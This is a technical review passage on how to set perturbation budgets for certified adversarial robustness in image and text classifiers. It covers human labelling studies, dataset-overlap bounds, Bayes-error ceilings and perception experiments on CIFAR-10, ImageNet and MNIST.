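The evidence that labels change on CIFAR-10 is stronger at three or four times the standard radius. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran three online studies with 399 participants, one for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. One group saw original images, a second saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered within the same limit to mislead people as well. With separate groups, nobody had to judge how similar two pictures were, because pictures that people identify as different objects can't be equivalent.

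Sharif and colleagues report that people often saw different objects in images within the limits used in earlier research. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues report that L∞ changes of size 25/255 reliably misled people. Sharif and colleagues also describe small photographs that look the same after a slight rotation or shift, even though their L∞ distance from the originals is at least 0.87, almost nine times 25/255. Any L∞ radius large enough to include these harmless changes would therefore also include the edits that changed people's answers.

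*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used a network trained to resist only much smaller perturbations to show that changes at a radius of 32/255 can blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two later defences still aimed for robustness at 32/255, and suggest that such models may already be too invariant. They also suggest using the blending method to automate the search for invariance-based examples in photographs. Their own search for digits compares images pixel by pixel, which works poorly for photographs.

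Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, needed a maximum radius for a score that averages accuracy over many radii. They judged by eye, without testing other viewers, that people could still recognise CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 but not beyond 30/255. The 30/255 limit roughly agrees with the other evidence, but the judgement about 16/255 is hard to reconcile with the images Bartoldson and colleagues found that looked like other classes at 8/255. A few sample images can easily miss a change that affects 3% of a dataset, and how the perturbed images look also depends on how robust the attacked network is.

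The same dependence appears on ImageNet at 16/255, a radius Kurakin and colleagues had chosen as barely noticeable. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) attacked ImageNet networks trained to resist 16/255 and saw what looked like parts of other objects laid over the photographs. They concluded that the radius was probably too large. All three networks they tested at 16/255 had less than 8% accuracy under untargeted attack, while their own method reached 47% at 4/255. They judged the images by eye and didn't measure how often people would change the label.

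Tramèr and colleagues cite another example at 16/255, from Co and colleagues (2018), in which a patterned change gives a photograph of a cat the appearance of a printed shower curtain. "Shower curtain" and several kinds of cat are all ImageNet classes, so the change could alter the correct label. A random change of the same size has no semantic meaning. Whether the patterned change alters the correct label is debatable, because a cat printed on a curtain is still a picture of a cat, and the dataset allows only one label per image.

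These findings provide no direct evidence against the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues list label changes on datasets other than CIFAR-10 as an open question.

### Small objects and the L2 norm

An L2 limit raises a separate problem because it allows large changes confined to a small area. The strawberry that replaced a tennis ball was one example. Tramèr and colleagues show another, in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph. The edit has an L2 norm of only 19.

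A rough calculation shows how the size of the object matters. Suppose an edit replaces k pixels of a colour image and changes their values by a typical (root-mean-square) amount r. The edit affects 3k values, so its length is

‖δ‖₂ = r · √(3k).

Halving the width and height of the object divides k by four and halves the length of the edit. With r at 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, a given radius is enough to repaint the following area of a 224 × 224 photograph:

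| L2 radius | Pixels replaced | Roughly a square of | Share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 × 2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 48 | 7 × 7 | 0.1% |
| 19 | 1,925 | 44 × 44 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 4,800 | 69 × 69 | 9.6% |

By this estimate, a radius of 3 is safe for a photograph that a bird fills, at least against simple replacement, but not for one whose label depends on something seven pixels wide, such as a distant traffic light. Larger objects can be replaced when contrast is low. If an object differs from its replacement by only a tenth of the pixel range, a radius of 3 covers 300 pixels, or a square of about 17 × 17.

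Changing a photograph's label doesn't always require replacing one object with another. Many photographs contain more than one object, and painting over a small one with background may leave another as the obvious label. If nothing else in the picture belongs to a class, this only moves the picture into the garbage class.

Scaling the radius with image size can also make it too large. Increasing L2 radii in proportion to √d, as *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* does, is reasonable if a larger image shows the same scene in finer detail, because each object then covers more pixels. But a larger image may instead show a wider scene, in which each object covers as many pixels as before. Going from 224 × 224 to 896 × 896 would raise a radius of 3 to 12, which is enough to replace a 28 × 28 road sign that could not have been replaced at the original radius.

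Unlike L2, L∞ limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a radius of 8/255 can't replace a bright bird with a pineapple, however small the bird is. It can still allow a label change when an object differs only faintly from something else, whatever the object's size. Anyone choosing an L2 radius therefore needs to know how large the relevant objects are, while for L∞ they need to know how much those objects stand out.

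### Evidence that robust training makes models less invariant

Several studies seem to contradict the claim that robust training makes models ignore too much. One that Tramèr and colleagues discuss, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019), reports that pairs of images with different true labels but nearly the same internal representation are common in ordinary networks and hard to find in robust ones.

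The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. A network first turns an image into a list of internal numbers, then uses them to pick a label. Suppose its scores for cat, dog and ship are 5, 1 and 0 for one image, and 2, 1.9 and 0 for another. Both images get the label "cat" despite their different scores. A network's internal numbers can therefore change when the object changes, while the label stays the same. A certificate covers only the label, and only for images within the radius. Engstrom and colleagues' result is not limited by distance.

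Later studies tested whether people share these internal invariances. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes a test that changes one image until its representation matches that of a second image. People then say which of the two original images the altered one resembles. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network, people's answers matched the network's representation 93% of the time.

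Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image while the network's score for one class, such as "cup", stays nearly the same. They measured the difference either in pixels or in one of the network's internal layers. Twenty-five people then tried to name the class from twelve options, and recognised images from a robust network, trained at an L2 radius of 3, more often than images from an ordinary network. The advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference in a deeper layer, so the robust network's more abstract invariances don't fully match people's.

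In one test, the images were on average 271 away from the starting image in L2, about ninety times the training radius. The search also used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures. The results show what kinds of distant images the network typically accepts. A single nearby image chosen by an attacker can make a certificate fail, and the search was not designed to find one.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied images that a network assigns to a class but people don't. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated in how many independent directions the accepted images vary. The estimate is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network, about 250 for the most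 robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Robust networks thus accept a narrower range of images than ordinary ones, but still a far wider range than people would.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from CIFAR-10 photographs and made large changes that preserve the network's correct answer. The network stayed 100% accurate at every size of change. Five people classified the same images:

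| Minimum L2 length of the change | People's accuracy | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% |

Each figure for altered images is based on at most 23 answers, so the margins of error are wide. People did no worse on images altered by 2.5 than on unaltered photographs, even though 2.5 is five times the usual L2 radius for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack at the largest size. However, the altered pictures mostly turned into coloured noise, which belongs in the garbage class, and the changes weren't designed to produce another object. Neither 2026 paper measures how often a photograph's true label can change within a standard radius, so the CIFAR-10 count from 2024 is still the closest thing to an estimate.

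### Text

For text, a radius can count edits, such as the number of words replaced. Even the smallest radius, one word, can include sentences with different labels. Replacing one word turns "The acting was superb" into "The acting was excellent", which a film-review classifier should label the same way, or into "The acting was dreadful", which has the opposite label. Both sentences are one word away from the original, so no radius can include the first and exclude the second.

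Chen and colleagues (2022) call a language model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning of the input stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They describe a trade-off between these two kinds of error, much like the one in images.

Label-changing edits are easier to make in text than in photographs because people can write them directly. Tramèr and colleagues point to Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to change the meaning of a document with as few edits as possible. Each successful rewrite gives an upper limit on that document's label-change distance.

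A certificate for text therefore needs a rule about which words may replace which, as well as a limit on how many. Whether a substitution preserves the label depends on the sentence, so a list of synonyms can allow swaps that change it. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are interchangeable in a review that praises a hotel's prices, but replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" in "The lobby looked cheap" removes the complaint.

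## Estimating the upper limit from the data

Several checks on a radius need only a labelled dataset, so researchers can run them before asking anyone to judge altered images. These checks can show that a radius is too large, but a radius that passes them may still be too large.

### The overlap test

A classifier can be correct and certified at radius ε on two images of different classes only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the image halfway between them is within ε of both and would need two labels. The overlap test checks for pairs from different classes that are no more than 2ε apart. At most one image in each such pair can count towards certified accuracy, whatever the model or proof method.

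Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into a limit for a whole dataset with two classes. They measure the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, and mark the pairs that are 2ε or less apart. They then find the largest number of marked pairs that have no image in common. Each of these pairs costs the classifier at least one image. With k images per class and m such pairs,

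certified accuracy ≤ 1 − m/(2k).

For example, 300 pairs among 2,000 images per class would limit certified accuracy to 92.5%. Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that some classifier reaches this limit, so the same images can't give a stricter one.

With more than two classes, counting pairs can miss losses. If photographs of a cat, a dog and a fox all overlap, only one of the three can count, but the method finds just one pair and subtracts one image instead of two. The limit is still valid but higher than necessary. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) lists later methods for many classes, including one based on a "conflict hypergraph", which records overlapping groups as well as pairs.

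The extreme case is an L∞ radius of 0.5, where every ball contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that image only one label, so only images with that label can be certified as correct. Certified accuracy is therefore at most 50% with two equally common classes and 10% with ten, which is also achievable by always predicting the same class. Bhagoji and colleagues tested two classes from each of three datasets and found almost no overlap between the classes' L∞ balls at any radius below 0.5.

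In L2, overlaps start at a radius of about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10, according to *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), which also compares two classes at a time. The CIFAR-10 figure is eight times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed to converge above a radius of 1.5, which is well below 4, so overlap was probably not the reason.

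If a radius ε fails the overlap test, no model can have 100% certified accuracy on the dataset at that radius. This doesn't prove that any true label changes within ε, because the halfway image may belong in the garbage class, as uniform grey does. The limit from Bhagoji and colleagues can only show that a radius is too big, although they suggest using it to decide whether a radius is "big or small".

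### Distances to the nearest other class

Measuring how far each image is from the nearest image of another class covers every radius at once. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average these distances over m training images to get a single number:

κ = (1/m) · Σᵢ min { ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ : yⱼ ≠ yᵢ }.

κ is 0.72 for MNIST images of 4s and 5s and 0.39 for CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image to an L2 length of 1, so the values are not directly comparable with the standard radii. As a rough conversion, a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, so a κ of 0.39 corresponds to a distance of about 11, more than twenty times the usual radius.

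Fawzi and colleagues used κ to judge classifiers, not to choose a radius. They call a classifier non-robust if the average change needed to flip its prediction is far smaller than κ. On the digits, that average was 0.08 for a linear classifier and 0.32 for the best nonlinear one. On the photographs, no classifier averaged more than 0.06.

κ would be a poor choice of radius. It is an average, so many images have a neighbour of another class that is closer than κ. It also depends on the size of the dataset, because adding images can only bring each image's nearest neighbour closer. And it is larger for the digits than for the photographs, although a few strokes are enough to turn one digit into another.

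In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report the smallest L∞ distance between training images, rather than the average, for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet. Overlaps begin at a radius of half that distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Overlaps begin at | Common radius |
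|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 | 4/255 |

All four common radii pass the overlap test, though those for MNIST and SVHN pass only narrowly. The MNIST radius of 0.4 fails, as does the radius of 32/255 that some CIFAR-10 defences aimed for. Yang and colleagues' margins look wider on two of the datasets because they compare their distances with radii smaller than the common ones, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) for Restricted ImageNet.

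They also had to remove a few images. One SVHN image appeared twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three Restricted ImageNet images appeared twice, labelled as both cat and dog. Identical images with different labels fail the overlap test at every radius. Because the smallest distance depends on a single pair, one labelling mistake can reduce it to zero, whereas the same mistake barely affects Bhagoji and colleagues' count.

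Yang and colleagues summarise the distances as three to seven times typical radii. This factor compares ε with the whole distance between two images, but the perturbation regions around the images begin to overlap when ε reaches half that distance. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) mistakenly applies the factor to the half-distance, which doubles the apparent safety margin. With the radii that Yang and colleagues use, the half-distance is only about 1.5 times the radius on SVHN and 3.4 times on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it is 1.2 times the usual radius of 0.3.

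### Why wide separation does not make a radius safe

Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all of them and constant within r of each one. The classifier returns the class nearest to the input. If an attacker changes an image by less than r, the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays the same.

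They also showed that ordinary networks can come close to this by training some on the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network correctly classified 100% of the unaltered test images and 99.99% under attack at 8/255. The 99.99% figure is not certified, and neither figure measures performance on new images because the network was trained on the test set. The experiment does show that the dataset's labels allow a prediction that stays constant within 8/255 of each image.

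A constant prediction within some radius of x may be wrong even if no dataset image of another class lies within that radius. The nearest dataset image of another class is a valid label change, so its distance from x is an upper bound on the label-change distance ε*(x). The smallest edit that changes the label usually produces an image that isn't in the dataset. Showing that a radius is safe would require a lower bound on ε*(x).

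The human studies described earlier show how large the difference can be. An MNIST radius of 0.3 passes the overlap test on every training image, yet hand-made edits within that radius changed the label of 26% of digits. At 0.4, no test digit's ball overlaps with that of a training digit of another class, yet such edits changed the label of 88%. On CIFAR-10, the closest training photographs of different classes are 54/255 apart, but at a radius of 8/255, about a seventh of that distance, roughly 2.8% of attacked test photographs clearly showed another class.

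One reason is that the L∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel value that differs most. On MNIST, the average distance from a test digit to the nearest training digit of another class is 0.990, and the largest possible distance is 1. Two digits are at this maximum distance if a single pixel is white in one and black in the other. Someone editing a digit can avoid changing any pixel that much by making many smaller changes.

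Another reason is that the dataset contains very few of the possible images. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a training image and the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. The average therefore mostly reflects how sparsely the dataset covers the space of possible images. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, so it does depend on the real classes.

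The search that Tramèr and colleagues used to alter digits gives a tighter bound on ε*(x), but still only an upper one.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover actual datasets and not every image that could occur. They write that some dogs may look like cats, but that such images are rare in clean benchmarks. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes the separation as a minimal distance between real-world objects of different classes, but these measurements can't establish such a minimum.

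### The Bayes-error ceiling

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the opposite assumption, that some images don't have one certain label. For instance, a photograph of an animal from behind might show either a cat or a dog. Even the best possible classifier then makes some mistakes, and statisticians call its error rate the Bayes error. If p(k|x) is the probability that input x has label k, the best classifier always picks the most probable label, and the Bayes error is the average of

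1 − maxₖ p(k|x)

over all inputs.

A certificate requires the label at x to apply throughout the ball around x. Zhang and Sun model this requirement by spreading each input's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the distribution of each class. (The mathematical name for this operation is convolution.)

Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, equally common and very similar. One kind shows a cat 90% of the time, and the other shows a dog 90% of the time. The best classifier labels the first kind "cat" and the second "dog", and is wrong 10% of the time. If blurring mixes the two kinds completely, every photograph has an even chance of being a cat or a dog, and the best error rate rises to 50%. If both kinds had shown a cat 90% of the time, the best error rate would have stayed at 10% after blurring.

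Blurring can't reduce the Bayes error. After blurring, the probability of each class at a point is an average of that class's probabilities at nearby points. For any one class, this average can't exceed the average of the highest class probability at each of those points, so the best classifier can't be right more often than before.

Zhang and Sun work this out for Moons, an artificial dataset of points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents with random scatter. They know the exact formula for each crescent, so they don't need to estimate anything from samples. The Bayes error is 8.54%, and blurring with an L∞ radius of 0.15 raises it to 9.24%.

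That alone would allow an accuracy of 90.76%. But a prediction can't be constant on a ball that crosses the boundary between the two predicted classes, so Zhang and Sun also count every point within the radius of that boundary as an error. This raises the total error rate to 14.28%, so certified accuracy can be at most 85.72%. Their trained network reached 84.24%.

Blurring at the same radius has a larger effect on Chan, a second artificial dataset with finer detail. It raises the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66% and changes the more likely class in one region.

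Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimate it for CIFAR-10 with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known image and adds up the bumps. At an L∞ radius of 2/255, this gives an upper limit of 67.49%. Their own certified network reached 60.12%.

### Testing the ceiling

In 2026, Melis and colleagues reported 65.08% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 2.4 points below this ceiling. The result is compatible with the ceiling but doesn't confirm it, because it would be equally compatible with a ceiling of 80%.

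Any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so the nearest-class classifier has 100% certified accuracy at radius 2/255 on all 50,000 training images. It memorises the training set and would do badly on new photographs, but it shows that 67.49% is not a limit for every set of CIFAR-10 images. That figure could at most be a limit for new photographs from the same source.

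The formula behind the ceiling is also wrong, because it effectively counts the radius twice. Zhang and Sun use the blurred distribution to calculate what share of inputs lies too close to the boundary, but test inputs come from the original distribution.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog, and the radius is 0.4. A classifier that separates them at 0.5 is correct and constant within 0.4 of every input, so its certified accuracy is 100%. Blurring spreads the cats evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and the dogs from 0.6 to 1.4. The formula counts a point as an error if it is within 0.4 of both ranges, that is, if it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A quarter of the blurred points in each class lie there, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

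The ceiling is therefore not a proven upper limit, even for a dataset such as Moons whose exact distribution is known. The proof that blurring can't reduce the Bayes error still holds.

Another problem on CIFAR-10 is that the ceiling depends on the width of the bumps in the density estimate as well as on the photographs. Training photographs of different classes are far more than 2/255 apart, so the estimated classes mix at that scale only if the bumps are wide enough to meet. Widening the bumps would lower the ceiling.

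### Counting whether neighbours are correct

Zhang and Sun also score their trained networks by a stricter rule, similar to the exact-in-the-ball test. They sample labelled neighbours inside each ball and count an input only if the network correctly predicts each sampled neighbour's own label.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Usual certified accuracy | When neighbours must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Moons, 0.15 | 84.24% | almost 0% |
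| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

FashionMNIST is a set of small grey pictures of clothing. These percentages are scores of particular networks, not ceilings for all classifiers.

The Moons result shows why the stricter scores are hard to interpret. The two crescents overlap, so a point in the overlap can have either label. If its label agrees with the prediction 99% of the time, the probability that all samples at that point agree is 37% for 100 samples and 0.004% for 1,000. The score therefore falls towards zero as the sample grows, even for the best possible classifier.

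No CIFAR-10 training photograph is within 2/255 of a training or test photograph of another class, so the neighbours that lowered the score were probably samples from the estimated distribution, not real photographs. If so, the drop from 60.12% to 54.26% doesn't show that people would see a different object in about 6% of the balls.

Zhang and Sun show in a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), that the limit becomes less strict if a model may change its prediction on a small share of each ball. Such exceptions may be acceptable for random disturbances, but an attacker can search for the inputs that the guarantee leaves out.

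### What the two approaches assume

For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Yang and colleagues' separation measurements give an upper limit of 100% on certified accuracy, while Zhang and Sun's Bayes-error calculation gives 67.49%. Yang and colleagues assume that every image has one certain label, and their result extends to new images only if the dataset represents them well. Zhang and Sun assume that labels can be uncertain and that their estimated density represents the images between the known ones.

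Zhang and Sun have good evidence that some labels are uncertain. In CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10 that they cite, human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the images. However, this uncertainty explains only a small part of the 32.5 points between their ceiling and 100%. They estimate that the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is 5.2% or less before blurring, so at least 27 of those points come from blurring the estimated density and from the boundary count.

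They also prove that the Bayes error is above zero only if the same input can occur with different labels. The CIFAR-10 training set has no identical images with different labels, since its closest images of different classes are 54/255 apart, so the disagreement is about images outside the dataset. The separation measurements leave these images out, and the density estimate labels them by the nearest bumps, without anyone having looked at them.

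## Measuring the upper limit with people

The most direct way to set a perceptual budget is to run an experiment with people, because someone has to look at an altered photograph to tell whether it still shows a cat. Researchers alter images by known amounts, show them to participants and record their answers to a question. Asking "Can you see a change?" measures the noticing threshold, while asking "What is this?" measures the label-preserving limit. Only the second question bears on the label-change distance ε*(x).

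### Noticing a change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to spot altered photographs of birds. Each person judged 50 images of 224 × 224 pixels, made from ten photographs. Each photograph appeared in its original form and with attacks at L∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before judging, participants saw examples of unaltered images, an obvious alteration at 8/255 and a faint one at 1/255.

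People almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most of the images altered at 4/255 and over 80% of those altered at 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, so a change of that size is often visible on a larger photograph to someone looking for it.

Other studies found much lower rates. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each, separated by a short blank, and asked whether the two were the same. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean".

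| Study | What people saw | Noticed at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single images, after examples | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Two images in succession | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Single images | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the task, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants knew what to look for and saw five versions of each bird. The pattern of the change also matters. In a second test in the 2026 paper, ten people looked at 40 images, each altered by one of four attacks with the same L∞ limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from another, so the L∞ limit alone can't predict what people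 notice.

Detection rates also need a false-alarm rate for comparison, because someone who calls every image altered will detect every alteration. Laidlaw and colleagues included pairs of identical images, and people called 4.1% of those different, so the 11% at 4/255 is only about seven points above the false-alarm rate. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original face images with altered copies side by side, with "both images are the same" as a third option, and did no better than chance at 4/255.

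### When visibility matters

The noticing threshold matters when a person inspects the input and would act on anything odd. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones in systems with human operators, because operators can catch the large ones. On that view, a radius of 2/255 might cover most of the attacks an operator would miss. However, their participants were expecting alterations, and four out of five images had one. An operator who isn't expecting an attack will presumably miss more, so a radius based on these detection rates would be too small.

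An attacker has no reason to avoid visible changes if nobody looks at the input, as with an automatic filter for uploaded pictures. A visible change may also look innocent, because people routinely crop, compress and retouch their photographs. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on face recognition that make a face look slightly older or change its pose or expression. The paper allows visible edits but limits their size so that a human observer would still see the same person, which keeps the label correct.

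### A worked procedure

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022; a different team from *LipNeXt*'s) gives the most complete procedure for turning human judgements into a requirement. Its example is a component that recognises cars in photographs. The principle is that if a change to a photograph doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the component's either.

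They first chose which changes to test. CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, has 1,470 entries, and they kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about camera focus. Of 50 transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They tested eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter and a shift in the red, green and blue values.

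Next they needed a common scale. The setting of a transformation is a poor measure of its effect, since brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car and brightening a pale one can hide it. They therefore used visual information fidelity (VIF), an image-quality score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined the visual change as

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

or zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that nothing of the original is left.

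About 2,000 people then labelled the images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people labelled each image. That produced 40,000 labels for the altered images and 40,000 for the originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so no one could answer from memory.

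To estimate the tolerated range, they grouped the pairs by Δᵥ, calculated people's accuracy in each group, smoothed the results into a curve and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. This value, t_c, is the limit for the first of two requirements:

- Correctness-preservation: for changes up to t_c, the component's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
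- Prediction-preservation: for changes up to a second limit, t_p, the component must keep its original prediction at least as often as it does under the very smallest changes.

Engineers need true labels for the test images to check the first requirement, but they can check the second on unlabelled images from the place where the system will operate. The table gives the limits for the four transformations that Hu and colleagues tested on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

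| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy did not fall until frost had removed 84% of the visual information, and their answers stayed consistent up to 91%. (For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead of 0.87.) The limits differ between the two datasets, and Hu and colleagues warn against reusing them for a different kind of image. The limits were stable within ImageNet, where two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave curves that matched the full results.

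None of the 13 models tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but some of these failures mean little. Under Gaussian noise, a standard ResNet-50 was 99.08% accurate where the requirement was 99.53%, and the shortfall of 0.45 points was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes only if there is strong evidence that it meets the requirement, so one that exactly matched the requirement would still fail 95% of the time. Other gaps were large, including an eight-point shortfall for one CIFAR-10 model under changes of contrast.

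If the tolerated range ends where a drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant, a smaller study will give a larger range, because with fewer labels only a bigger drop is significant. A more cautious rule ends the range at the first point where the data can't rule out a drop large enough to matter.

### Average tolerance and the worst change

These limits can't serve as certified radii, because a certificate covers every change inside the ball, including the most damaging one. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings of each transformation at random, so t_c measures how much frost people tolerate on average. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 14 kinds of corruption, 16 categories and 7,718 participants in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, and they state that they measure average-case performance.

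Converting the limits to a norm would make matters worse. If tolerable frost turns a single black pixel white, the frost's L∞ size is 1, and an L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

The same problem arises when researchers measure tolerance in a norm from the start, because people tolerate much larger random changes than deliberately chosen ones, as Gaziv and colleagues showed. Labellers must therefore see edits made to change the label.

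How well those edits work depends on the method used to make them. Gaziv and colleagues measured the L2 length each method needed before people chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time. Edits made with their network trained at a radius of 3 needed a length of 9. Blending in a photograph of the intended animal needed 47, and edits made with an ordinary network never reached 10% in the range tested. A researcher who had tried only blending would have put the limit about five times too high. Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds on how easily people's answers can change, because the networks are imperfect models of human vision.

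A length of 9 is also close to the 9.4 at which Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed only 51% of L2 attacks. The attacks and viewing conditions differed, so this isn't evidence that a change altered the label without being noticed. But it suggests that the noticing rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the effects of another.

Researchers have three main ways to make suitable edits. A program can move the image towards a similar one from another class, a person can work in an image editor that enforces the limit, or an attack can target a model that relies on the same features as people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives examples of the third, from attacks on a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image. At 8/255, these attacks "not infrequently" changed what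 people saw as well as what the classifier predicted, turning a house into a road and the sea into a mountain, though the paper gives no count.

Once an edit Δ has changed an image's label, weaker versions of it can tighten the estimate. New participants label x + tΔ for values of t between 0 and 1. If most of them still see the new class at t = 0.6, then ε*(x) is at most 0.6 · ‖Δ‖. Repeating this for many images gives an upper bound on each label-change distance and a lower bound on the label-change rate v(ε) at every radius.

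A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Suppose researchers try to change the labels of 300 randomly chosen images within some radius and fail every time. If their method worked on 1% of all images, 300 failures in a row would have a probability of about 5%, so they can conclude with 95% confidence that it works on less than about 1%. This conclusion covers only their method. On MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4, for example, a person with an image editor succeeded far more often than a program. At best, a study can try several strong methods and report the effort spent on each.

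### Design choices

Viewing time should depend on how the true label is defined. Hu et al., Gaziv et al. and Shen et al. all showed images for 200 milliseconds, which allows a fairer comparison with a network that processes the image in a single pass. But if the true label is defined as the considered judgement of a careful labeller, participants should have as long as they want, because brief viewing adds mistakes unrelated to the edit, and some of them will look like label changes.

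Participants should see images at the same resolution as the model, because a sharper version may make the class clear when the model's input is ambiguous. People will misread some small images even without any alteration, so every study needs unaltered images as a control, like those that Jacobsen and colleagues included in their digit study. Gaziv and colleagues also included blue circles and triangles, which nobody should get wrong, to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and they corrected the results accordingly.

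The wording of the question alone can produce apparent label changes. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people saw attacked photographs with the network's wrong label and said whether they agreed with it. They accepted 22% of these labels. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the suggested label may have been reasonable before the attack. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking "What is this?" without suggesting a label, or by also asking the same question about the original photograph.

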